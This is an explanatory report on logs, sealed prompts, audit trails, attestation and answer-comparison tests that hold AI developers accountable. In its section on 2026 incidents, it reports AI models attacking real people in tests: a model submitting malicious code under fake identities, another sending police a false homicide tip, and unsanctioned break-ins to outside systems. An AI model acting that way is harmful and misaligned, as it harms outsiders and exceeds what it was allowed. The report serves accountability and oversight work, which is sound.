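Logs have failed too. In 2020 an attacker gained access to the signing key of a log run by DigiCert, another certificate authority, through a flaw in server-management software. In 2021 one wrong bit in a second DigiCert log left its entries permanently inconsistent with a root it had already signed. In March 2026 the Chrome team moved Cloudflare's Raio logs to "Rejected" status because of intermittent outages, as Luke Valenta explained in a discussion started by Vasily (2026), in *Static CT Logs*. Logs can fail in these ways even when their operators are honest, which is a good reason to put important records in two independent logs.

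In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (September 2026), Treitz and Robert Künnemann formally analyzed how systems handle dishonest operators. They used a program called Tamarin to search for sequences of events in which someone cheats and escapes blame. A system passes only if it identifies every party responsible for a false certificate and accuses nobody innocent.

Certificate Transparency exposes a false certificate if the log operators and the monitor are honest, but not if a log operator colludes with the certificate authority. In that case, the operator signs a promise to log the false certificate but never does. The browser accepts the certificate because of the promise, and the monitor finds nothing to report. None of the browsers that Treitz examined requests an inclusion proof itself, partly because the request would reveal to the log's operator which site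 the user was visiting.

This seems to contradict Cheval and colleagues, who had verified a version of the system without trusting the log's operator. The results differ because the browser in their model checks the proofs itself, and Treitz points out that no popular browser does this.

Treitz also tested two proposed repairs. In the first, which Chrome has adopted, users who opt in send Google a random selection of the certificates and promises they encounter, and Google checks that the logs kept those promises. This removes the need for an honest log, but only for the certificates that Google checks. If Chrome checks each certificate with probability *p* and an attacker uses false ones *n* times, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in a thousand, the attacker has a 1% chance of being caught after ten uses and a 63% chance after a thousand. Mass attacks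 are therefore risky, but an attack on one person would probably succeed.

In the second repair, gossiping, browsers pass on the checkpoints they have seen, so the monitor can catch a log that shows different histories to different parties. But the monitor still doesn't have the missing certificate, so it can't tell whether the authority cheated or the log hid a harmless certificate.

The information people share determines whom they can blame. They can expose a bad log with just a checkpoint, but they need the certificate itself to expose a bad authority. Similarly, they can't use the hash of a secret system prompt to show that an AI developer broke a promise until somebody produces the prompt.

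Newer logs avoid the colluding-log problem by giving users' software an inclusion proof instead of a promise. Valsorda's best example is the Go Checksum Database, where Google records the hash of every package version that has passed through its download service for the Go programming language. The standard download command checks the proof for every package, and package authors don't have to manage any keys.

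### The building blocks in late 2026

A developer that wanted to log its documents would not have to invent much. The available parts differ in how finished they are.

**Rekor** is the public log of Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, and developers can also use Sigstore to sign model files. In October 2025 Sigstore released Rekor v2, which stores the log as static files and is cheaper to run. Sigstore planned to make v2 the default, but by July 2026 it had decided to keep its public service on v1 "for the foreseeable future", partly because signatures that can withstand quantum computers will soon force users to update their software anyway. Version 2 runs in production for those who choose it.

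Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* also warns that each instance of the log will eventually close, and advises users to keep the inclusion proof next to the file it covers. An investigator might arrive years after an instance has closed, and a developer that had relied on the live service to produce proofs could then have none. When Sigstore released v2, it said it would add built-in witnessing soon.

**SCITT** (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is a general architecture for logging signed statements. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes an *issuer* that signs a statement and a *transparency service* that checks it, logs it and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof.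 Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The service must also log its own rules for accepting statements, so it can't loosen them without leaving a record.

The standard for the software interfaces was still with the IETF's editors in late November, according to the IETF's page *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. The page also lists 39 related documents, many of them about AI, including proposals for recording agents' actions, models' refusals and the release of model weights. These are individual submissions that the working group hasn't adopted. Almost anyone can submit one, so the number of documents suggests interest more than use.

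**Timestamping services** are the most mature part, and Sigstore now runs a public one. Rekor v2 no longer returns a signed time with its proofs, so Sigstore's software gets one from a separate timestamping service. A log's operator can also post the log's root hash on a public blockchain, which serves much the same purpose as the weekly notice in the newspaper. *TAP* (Reijsbergen, Maw et al., 2022) uses this kind of public bulletin board to prevent split views in a system for checking bills and payments.

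**Witnesses** are less settled. The Witness Network keeps a shared list of logs that public witnesses use to configure themselves. In April 2026, transparency.dev listed one Google witness for development and one for staging, the last step before full service, and said the production witness was still in preparation. In June, IPng's *Certificate Transparency* described a similar position at a smaller operator, which had promised to support its test and staging witnesses until December 2029. A lawsuit over a harm in 2026 could easily continue past that date. The old signatures could still be verified, but only if someone had saved them along with the witnesses' public keys.

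### A log for AI documents

The IETF's 2021 draft of Certificate Transparency describes its method as a way to log any kind of data. Most of the work in adapting it to AI documents is deciding what an entry contains. Valsorda calls this the most important part of the design, because monitors need enough information to find the entries that concern them, and nobody can delete a private detail once it is logged.

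An entry for the June policy might contain:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The developer's legal name and key | Shows who made the statement |
| Subject | Health assistant, usage policy | Groups all versions of one document |
| Number | 3 | Makes a gap in the series visible |
| Hash | SHA-256 of the exact file | Fixes the wording |
| In force from | June 1, 2026, 00:00 GMT | Separates the effective date from the logging date |
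| Public copy | Web address, or "sealed" | Tells monitors where to look |

The log entry holds only the document's hash, and the document is stored elsewhere. If a policy turned out to contain a customer's name, the developer could take down the file without damaging the log. But the log can't restore a lost document, so archives are still necessary.

The developer would submit system cards, usage policies, behaviour specifications and safety frameworks, along with configuration changes, including new system prompts, classifier versions, routing rules and the identifiers of model weights. Submission should be automatic, since xAI's manual copying of prompts to GitHub shows what can go wrong otherwise. The deployment software would send an entry for each new prompt, wait for the receipt and only then switch the prompt on. Rekor v2 responds in a few seconds, which is fast enough even for an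 urgent safety patch.

Outsiders should be able to submit entries too. SCITT allows several issuers to make statements, even contradictory ones, about the same thing. If Open Terms Archive logged the hash of each policy it collected, a monitor could look for collected versions that the developer had never logged. Both parties would have to hash the text the same way, or a rotating box of links would again set off false alarms.

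The log also makes it harder for a developer to timestamp five drafts and later present only the most convenient one. Everyone could see all five entries, with their numbers and effective dates, and the developer would have to explain the other four. The developer could still hide the other drafts under misleading subject names, so the log's rules should limit who can create a new subject.

Five organisations with different interests would be a sensible starting set of witnesses, such as a university library, a standards body, an insurer, a consumer group and a rival developer. If four signatures were required, three witnesses would have to collude with the operator to create a split view. The operator could be almost anyone, since its honesty matters less once independent witnesses and monitors are in place. The developer could also register each entry in a second log, which SCITT allows.

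The log would be small. If 20 developers each recorded 50 changes a day for ten years, it would hold about 3.7 million entries, and an inclusion proof would take 22 hashes, or 704 bytes. By comparison, certificate authorities issue tens of millions of certificates every day. A watchdog group could download the entire AI log to an ordinary laptop. It would need the whole log because an inclusion proof doesn't show that an entry is the latest version. To find the policy in force on April 12, an investigator has to read every entry for that subject up to the date of the harm, and any later entries with an earlier stated effective date. Valsorda describes work on a verifiable index that would speed up such searches. Its designers expected to have it ready by the end of 2026.

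The engineering effort is a weak reason not to keep such a log. Valsorda added logging, privacy protection and witnesses to the key directory in 472 lines of code. Getting legal agreement on the subject names would probably take a developer longer than writing the code.

The closest working examples log software rather than policies and prompts. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes AICR, a project that records signed statements about its software in Rekor v2 by default, and Apple logs the software that runs on its AI servers. Among AI documents, the nearest equivalent is the system prompts that Anthropic and xAI have published, though both collections depend on outsiders to keep the older copies.

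### Sealing a prompt and opening it later

A developer can log a system prompt without publishing it by using a salted hash. The developer generates a salt of 32 random bytes, joins it to the prompt and logs the hash of the two together. Only the hash is public. If a court later asks for the prompt, the developer produces the text and the salt, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the log entry.

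Without the salt, a rival that had extracted most of the prompt could use a laptop to test a million possible wordings of the line about pharmacists in about a second. A fresh salt for each entry also hides whether a developer has gone back to an earlier prompt.

The salt must have a fixed length. Otherwise a dishonest developer could log a prompt beginning "Never discuss doses" and later claim that those words were the end of the salt. The joined data, and therefore the hash, would be the same. A rule that the first 32 bytes are the salt and the rest is the prompt prevents this.

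Developers should preferably seal each part of a prompt separately, with its own salt, and log a list of the hashes. Sealing the whole prompt as one block would force them to reveal all of it or nothing. For a chatbot, the list might have 12 entries covering the core prompt, the tool descriptions and the reminders. The developer could then reveal the section on medicines to a court and keep the section on detecting jailbreaks sealed. The court would still see that 11 of the 12 parts remained sealed.

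All of this depends on the developer keeping the text and the salt. If it loses either, nobody can open the entry, and outsiders can't tell whether the developer lost the material or is refusing to disclose it. Valsorda faces the same problem with encryption keys and saves each key before adding its hash to the log. A safer scheme would also put a copy of the prompt and salt in escrow. A court could treat a missing salt much as it would treat a missing document, and the log entry would at least prove that the document had existed.

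### False entries and missing ones

A log can preserve a false statement intact. If the developer logs one prompt while its servers use another, the inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures are still valid. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about SCITT, where registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it. The false entry is still useful, because an investigator who obtains the real prompt from a server or an employee can compare it with a signed, dated statement. Until then, the log may make the developer look more reliable than it is.

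Trusted timestamps make late entries easier to spot. If a developer logs a policy on August 20 and says it took effect on June 1, it can't hide the gap. There may be an innocent reason for the delay, but the developer would have to give it.

A change that the developer never logs leaves no trace. Numbering the entries doesn't help if the developer makes an unlogged edit on Tuesday, reverses it on Thursday and gives the next number to Friday's version. SCITT acknowledges that issuers can decline to register statements or register only some of them. It responds that people shouldn't accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust.

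Certificate Transparency works largely because browsers require certificates to be logged. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling say that browsers and other software should eventually refuse any certificate that isn't in a log. This effectively forces certificate authorities to log every certificate they issue, since unlogged ones wouldn't work in the main browsers.

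Whether the same pressure could work for AI depends on what the user receives. When someone downloads a model's weights, their software can hash the file, request an inclusion proof and refuse to run an unlogged version. The Go download command already checks software packages this way. A business customer could likewise reject new contract terms that come without a receipt.

A hosted chatbot's prompt, filters and routing stay on the developer's servers, so the user's app cannot hash them. The app could require every answer to name a logged configuration and include a receipt for it, but it would still accept answers from a server that named the approved configuration while running another. Hardware attestation is meant to show which configuration is actually running.

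Requiring a receipt with each answer would be worthwhile even for hosted systems, because the developer would have to commit to a particular configuration in each conversation. If a patient's transcript included a receipt for log entry 4,812 and an investigator later found that a different prompt had been running, the developer couldn't say that the log just hadn't been updated yet.

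## Audit trails kept inside the company

A receipt for a log entry helps an investigator only if the developer can still produce the records the entry refers to. These are the weights, the prompt, the filter settings, the test results and the message approving the launch, all of which are kept in the company's own systems. An internal audit trail links these records so that an investigator can trace a single answer back to the configuration behind it and the person who approved that configuration for release.

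*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives an invented example of how hard it is to investigate an AI system's behaviour without an audit trail. A bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to find out which model version was answering, with which prompt and settings, and who had approved them. In many companies, those details are scattered across emails, configuration files and several kinds of engineering log.

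### The configuration manifest

A *configuration manifest* is a file that lists every setting of one deployment. For the health assistant with the rule about pharmacists, it might contain:

| Field | Example | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Health assistant, UK phone app | Several set-ups can run under one product name |
| Weights | Snapshot name and hash of the weight files | The developer can point a name at new weights |
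| System prompt | Hashes of the template and every added block, plus the switches | A published core prompt is only part of the text |
| Safeguards | Dosage filter, version 14, threshold 0.8 | Filters change more often than weights |
| Routing | Hash of the routing rules | Shows which messages go to which model |
| Tools | Drug database, May 2026 edition | A correct model can repeat a wrong database entry |
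| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, medium reasoning effort | Both affect the answer |
| Serving software | Code and compiler versions | Bugs here can change the output |
| Network access | None, with the result of a test connection | The intended setting may be wrong |
| Promises in force | Hashes of the usage policy and system card | Connects the configuration to the claim record |
| Approval | Event 2,207: clinical safety lead, adults only | Names the person and the permitted scope |
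| Previous manifest | Its hash | Puts the changes in order |

Before hashing the manifest, the software writes it in a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing. Otherwise two files with identical settings could have different hashes because one listed the tools first.

Each request can then carry the hash:

1. When a server starts, it hashes the files it has actually loaded, fills in the manifest and computes the manifest's hash.
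2. A separate program looks for that hash in the list of approved manifests and sends no traffic to the server if it is missing.
3. For each request, the server logs the manifest's hash together with whatever varies between requests, such as the time, the random seed, the user's saved preferences and the filter scores.
4. The server returns the hash to the user with the answer.

The server that answers a request has to supply the configuration hash, because a central record of what was live at a given time may not show which configuration handled that request. Such a record would have misled anyone investigating Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, when a routing fault sent some requests to differently configured servers. It would also fail during an ordinary gradual launch, when a developer tries a new prompt on, say, 5% of users first.

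Storing a hash of the manifest in each log entry takes little space. If a manifest is 5 kilobytes and the assistant handles 100 million requests a day, the 32-byte hashes add 3.2 gigabytes a day, while full copies would add 500 gigabytes. The developer stores the manifest itself once.

### Recording decisions as well as settings

A manifest describes a set-up at one moment, and an audit trail records how it came about. Ojewale and colleagues, writing in January 2026, want the trail to run from the choice of training data through evaluation and deployment to incidents and repairs. Software generates many of the events, such as the start of a training run or a change of prompt. People add approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal control, within limits) and attestations, which the paper uses to mean staff statements about matters such as licensing or the completeness of tests.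 Each decision has a named owner, a reason, a scope and links to the supporting documents.

The design has three layers. In the first, small pieces of code called emitters attach to tools the company already uses and produce events in a common format. The second stores the events in a hash chain. The third lets an auditor check the chain, rebuild the timeline of one model and export part of it. The company can also log those exports to record who looked at what.

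An open-source Python library was written to show that a company can keep such an audit trail. It attaches to a common training program with a few lines of code. It also attaches to a web service, which then logs a hash of every request and response. Managers enter their decisions and reasons through a command-line tool. Each event becomes one line in a hash-chained file, and a verifier gives the position of the first mismatch.

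The evidence from Ojewale and colleagues is limited to code, a short sample log, and two cases worked through on paper, the mortgage case and one set in a hospital. They did not measure speed or storage or have auditors try the code, so their claim of "modest overhead" rests on how little code a team has to add. They call for field experiments.

The bank in the example would also find its settings by date, using the last configuration change before the complaint. This assumes that every server switches at once. Including the manifest's hash in each request removes that assumption.

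### Signed tool calls and a draft standard

*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates a record before it acts. The system uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to call outside tools. When a user asks for an analysis of a transaction log, for example, the software writes a small manifest with the request number, the model's name, the tool, the permitted scope ("read, analyze"), the applicable policy and the time. If the manifest breaks any rule, the system stops the call. Otherwise it signs the manifest, verifies it again before the tool runs, and adds it to a log built on a Merkle tree.

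They tested up to 50,000 of these manifests with three models. Verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices, and the system rejected more than 98.7% of expired, malformed, repeated or forbidden manifests. Up to 13 in every 1,000 bad manifests could have passed, which is a lot for a check meant to stop everything doubtful. The manifests also include the model's name but don't specify its weights or system prompt. They would complement a configuration manifest, and could include that manifest's hash as an extra field.

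*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a common structure for records of AI decisions, built on SCITT, hardware attestation and existing signature formats. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, which has not adopted it, and it expires on January 22, 2027. Its stated purpose is to start a discussion, and it specifies no protocol or file format. Kamimura has also submitted a companion individual draft for automated trading.

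Merkle proofs and sequence numbers can expose the removal of a record only if it once entered the log, so Kamimura goes too far in arguing that they would let an auditor confirm that no records are missing. Of the three designs, the Python library is closest to something a developer could use right away, but it is a demonstration. Jamshidi and colleagues' system is a research prototype.

### Where an internal log breaks down

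The employee who changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed xAI's review process, so a log built from review forms would not have recorded the change. With the start-up hashing described above, an unapproved prompt would produce a manifest with no matching approval event, which would serve as a warning. This check still fails if the employee can also switch off the recording.

Replaying a log's chain of events exposes an event that was changed or removed from the middle, but not events deleted from the end. If someone deletes the last 50 of 1,000 events, the remaining 950 still form a valid chain, and a verifier working from that file alone will find nothing wrong. Replay alone therefore can't rule out truncation, although Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor who replays the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated it.

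Administrators are harder to guard against, because anyone with write access can rewrite a plain hash chain like the Python library's. Signatures help only if the administrator can't use the signing key. A company can lock the key in a hardware module that never releases it, but anyone with permission to send entries to the module can get a false one signed. Jamshidi and colleagues exclude insiders from their security analysis.

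As with a public log, the best remedy for both problems is to give an outsider the latest hash and the number of entries at regular intervals. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes a similar method for records of training data, in which the raw logs stay private and only a hash goes onto a public blockchain. If the hash and count are sent hourly, a dishonest administrator can alter at most an hour's worth of entries undetected. The system should also log an entry every minute, even when nothing has happened, so that any gap needs explaining.

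Clock errors can mislead an investigator even when everyone is honest. Suppose the deployment system removes the pharmacist rule at 14:00:00, and a server whose clock runs three seconds fast logs the dangerous answer at 14:00:02. The timestamps place the answer after the change, but it actually came one second before. The manifest's hash in the request shows whether the rule was still in place, without relying on any clock.

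Timing matters more in Jamshidi and colleagues' system, which rejects old tool calls so that an attacker can't reuse them. They bound the risk from reuse by ε/*T*, where ε is the timing uncertainty from clock drift, network delay and checking time, and *T* is how long a call stays valid. If the uncertainty is two seconds and a call stays valid for one minute, the bound is 3.3%.

### Deleting a conversation and keeping its hash

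Users may ask a company to delete their conversations, and privacy law often obliges it to comply. Removing an entry would break the chain, so Kamimura describes two alternatives. The company can log only the hash of the text, as a policy log would, or it can encrypt the text and later destroy the key. Destroying the key also makes forgotten backups of the encrypted text unreadable, provided nobody has a copy of the key.

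The hash of a user ID needs a salt, as a sealed prompt does. Chen and colleagues replace each ID with its unsalted SHA-256 hash, which is weak protection if the IDs are easy to guess, as phone numbers would be.

Suppose the company has deleted a patient's conversation and its salt. The chain still verifies, and the log shows that the assistant answered someone at 14:02 under a particular manifest and that the dosage filter didn't fire, but the patient's question and the assistant's reply are gone. If the manifest contains the pharmacist rule, the investigator can't tell whether the model ignored it or the conversation never raised the issue it covers.

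After the company erases its copy of a conversation, the patient's own copy could serve as evidence, but nobody can match it to the hash without the salt. The company could solve this easily by including the salt whenever a user downloads a conversation. The patient could then prove long afterwards that the text was genuine, and a transcript that a claimant had trimmed would not match the hash.

The log should also record each deletion, the rule that required it, and the person or program that carried it out. An investigator can then distinguish a routine deletion, such as one scheduled after 30 days, from one made the morning after a complaint. The manifests contain little or no personal data, so the company can keep them for as long as the law requires or it considers prudent.

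### Two reconstructions from 2026

On July 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that some models in a cybersecurity test had acted against real people. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Security monitoring had detected traffic leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff then reviewed all 122 test runs using automated scanning and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Nine of those ten runs involved Mythos 5, a figure Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives.

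The saved transcripts also made an experiment possible. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by resuming the task from just before the malicious submission. They used the transcript to produce a summary of the model's earlier work, like those software periodically makes during long tasks, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet connection.

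They tried nine versions with between 0 and 16 additions, running each 25 times. Mythos 5 attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Reading the transcript could not have shown whether better information would have stopped the model.

The replay depended on unusually full records and access: unredacted transcripts, the model's complete written reasoning, and the same model with its cyber classifiers turned off. It still differed from the original run because Järviniemi and colleagues had replaced misleading words such as "persona" in the summary, and another program simulated the tools' responses. The result is therefore good evidence of how Mythos 5 tends to behave in that situation, but the original transcript remains the evidence of what it did in July.

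The incident Anthropic reconstructed was smaller and took longer to discover. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates it to July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model submitted a made-up witness tip about an unsolved killing through a Philadelphia police form. A spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

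Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and could quote both the tip and the model's instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Part of the fault therefore lay in the configuration. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic had evidently kept the record all along, so the delay came from finding it or from telling the police.

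In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Staff came across the set in August while preparing files for an outside evaluator. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no others as serious. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs and whose job it was to read them.

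In all four break-ins, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. A manifest that copied the intended setting would also have wrongly recorded that there was no access. If each test environment had tried to connect to the internet at start-up and logged the result, Anthropic could have found the affected runs by searching a single field.

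## Checking that the running model is the one on record

A configuration manifest comes from the developer's own servers. An investigator who doubts it can look for a signature on the weights, a signed report from the hardware, or statistical evidence in the model's answers. The first thing to consider, though, is the model's name, which is often the only identification a customer has kept.

### What the names promise

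*The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* summarises three developers' documentation. Anthropic describes its model identifiers as pinned snapshots, which don't change after release. Google's stable versions usually don't change either, but Google can point a "latest" alias at a new release. It promises advance notice of breaking changes. OpenAI also sells dated snapshots, and it publishes notices before it retires a model. The minimum notice depends on the type of release, and OpenAI recommends testing the replacement before switching.

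If a hospital's logs show only that it called a "latest" alias on April 12, it also needs a record of which model the alias pointed to that day. A snapshot is better evidence, but only while somebody can still run it, and outsiders can't once the developer retires the model.

These promises also don't bind the other companies that host a model. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many parameters. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found the redirect listed in Together AI's public changelog. A customer who logged the requested name, even with its version number, would have recorded the wrong model.

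### Gemini 3 Deep Think

In February 2026, outsiders couldn't tell which model was behind Google's Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) had described it as an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro for complex problems. On February 12, Google released an updated Deep Think that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any for Deep Think. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said that it had also run further safety tests and that they had shown the model was safe to release.

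A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited evaluations of its predecessor.

The test scores alone are weak evidence for that, because Deep Think is designed to improve answers at the time of use and could raise a score without new weights. Google's announcement is much stronger evidence. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* calls the new model "the upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think update, and SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported that this core had debuted in Deep Think. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first answer, unless Google counted 3.1 Pro as a version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google may well have run adequate tests before launch, but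 Gallagher describes no published results that an outsider could check.

Suppose someone was harmed while using Deep Think on February 15. The public safety report from before that date, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), covers the older model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) covers the newer one but gives its publication date only as "February 2026". If Google had logged a hash of the weights behind each release, an auditor could have compared the two. Matching hashes would have shown that both releases used the same weights, but different hashes would have been inconclusive because a minor update during the week could also have changed them.

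### Signing the weights

To sign a model, a developer can hash each of its files, list the hashes in a single document and sign the list. The Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing project provides tools for signing models. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) call the project a crucial building block but point out that it doesn't track how a model was made.

Their own framework, Atlas, adds that history. Take the health assistant, which the developer made by training an existing model further on medical text:

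1. Atlas hashes the existing model, the medical text and the training settings.
2. The training job runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the processor isolates from other software and from the machine's operator.
3. Atlas hashes the finished model and signs a record of the whole job with a key generated inside that environment.
4. The record goes into an append-only log. It includes the hash of the corresponding record for each input, so an auditor can trace the model back through earlier stages.

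Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype on top of Rekor. In preliminary tests on two fairly small models, it added less than 8% to training time. They report difficulties with attestation for GPUs, the chips used for most AI training, so the figure is weak evidence of the overhead for a frontier model.

With such a record, the developer could prove that the assistant's weights came from an approved model and approved medical text, but not that those weights were used to generate the patient's answer. A server can store a correctly signed file and load a different one. A signature is enough for people who run the model themselves, since they can check it against the file they load.

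### Attestation from the chip up

Attestation extends the check to the machine that answers. In outline, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it. The combined result is called a measurement.
3. The chip signs the measurement together with a fresh random number from the user's device, which prevents the server from reusing an old report.
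4. The device checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then looks for the measurement in a published log of approved software.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, applies this idea to AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple logs the measurement of every production release and lets outside researchers inspect the software. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers with a logged measurement can read it. If Apple put unlisted software on a server, phones that followed the rules would not send requests to that server.

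This check is easier for Apple than for most AI developers because Apple makes both the phone and the server. Someone who opens a chatbot in a web browser has no comparable software to check the server. Apple also designed the system for privacy, so its servers don't keep a request after answering it. An investigator could get excellent evidence of what software the server ran but would have to find the conversation on the user's phone.

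Attestation covers only what the hardware or the attested software measures. If the health assistant's server fetches its system prompt from a database after startup, someone could delete the pharmacist rule without changing the measurement. To detect this, the measured program would have to hash the prompt and the other entries in the configuration manifest each time it loaded them.

The measurement is also of little use until someone has worked out what the software does. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, argue that this requires open-source components and a way to verify the hashes of the weights. They also tested how much attestation slowed a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by less than 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and the wait for the first token rose by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds.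 A model spread across many chips could slow down more, but on these results, speed is a poor reason for a developer to rule out attestation.

Cai and colleagues describe the result as shifting trust from the provider to the hardware manufacturer. However, researchers have extracted secrets from trusted execution environments by observing timing and memory use, exploiting faulty firmware, and attaching equipment to a machine's memory. Anyone who extracts the signing key can produce a valid report for software that isn't running. Manufacturers can patch firmware and revoke stolen keys, but physical attacks are harder to fix.

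Physical attacks matter especially here because the company under investigation may keep the machines in its own building. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude these attacks from Atlas's security analysis, along with attacks based on timing and similar clues. Still, a developer would need far more skill and planning to forge a hardware report than to edit an ordinary log. Cryptographic proofs of the computation would not rely on the chip, but Cai and colleagues consider them too slow for large models.

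### Testing the answers

Outsiders can also compare a system's answers without help from its developer. The same prompt can produce different answers, so they need a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an influential version. Suppose an auditor sends 25 prompts to the health assistant ten times each in March, and repeats this in June. For any two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token. The test combines three averages:

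*difference = (March with March) + (June with June) − 2 × (March with June)*

If two March answers match at 20 positions on average, two June answers also match at 20, and a March answer matches a June answer at 14, the difference is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. If the system has not changed, the difference should be close to zero.

To test whether a difference of 12 could be due to chance, the auditor pools the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and calculates the difference again. If only 8 of 1,000 such shuffles give a difference of 12 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

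In simulations of this size, with answers of up to 50 tokens, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory. The test detected the mildest quantization much less often. It always detected when one model was swapped for another, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four swaps.

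In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single company. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the Llama weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while Together AI's passed every one. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses as a conflict of interest. The researchers say they showed no provider the results before publication.

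The test is weaker against a provider trying to hide a substitution. When Cai and colleagues replaced only a fifth of the answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with those from a quantized copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than the false alarm rate. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

Simpler checks did no better. Software trained to distinguish the quantized models' writing from the originals' was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name is unreliable because a system prompt can make it give a different one. Even with randomness turned off, none of 100 answers from commercial services exactly matched those of a local copy, so the lack of an exact match isn't evidence of cheating.

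All these comparisons need a trustworthy reference. Anyone with enough computing power can run Meta's published Llama weights to produce one, but outsiders have no copy of Claude or GPT. For those models, they can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

### Monitoring for a few cents or dollars a year

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that repeating the test from *Model Equality Testing* every hour would cost about $146 a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices. They cut this to 14 cents by sending only the letter "x" and requesting a single token. Some services return log probabilities along with the token, which show how much probability the model assigned to each of several possible tokens. They vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them before applying a shuffle test.

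From June 2025, the researchers checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, including nine at Fireworks and none at OpenAI. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. The 37 changes are therefore unconfirmed, though the researchers reported a change only when the signal rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They needed a high threshold because an hourly test with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year for each endpoint.

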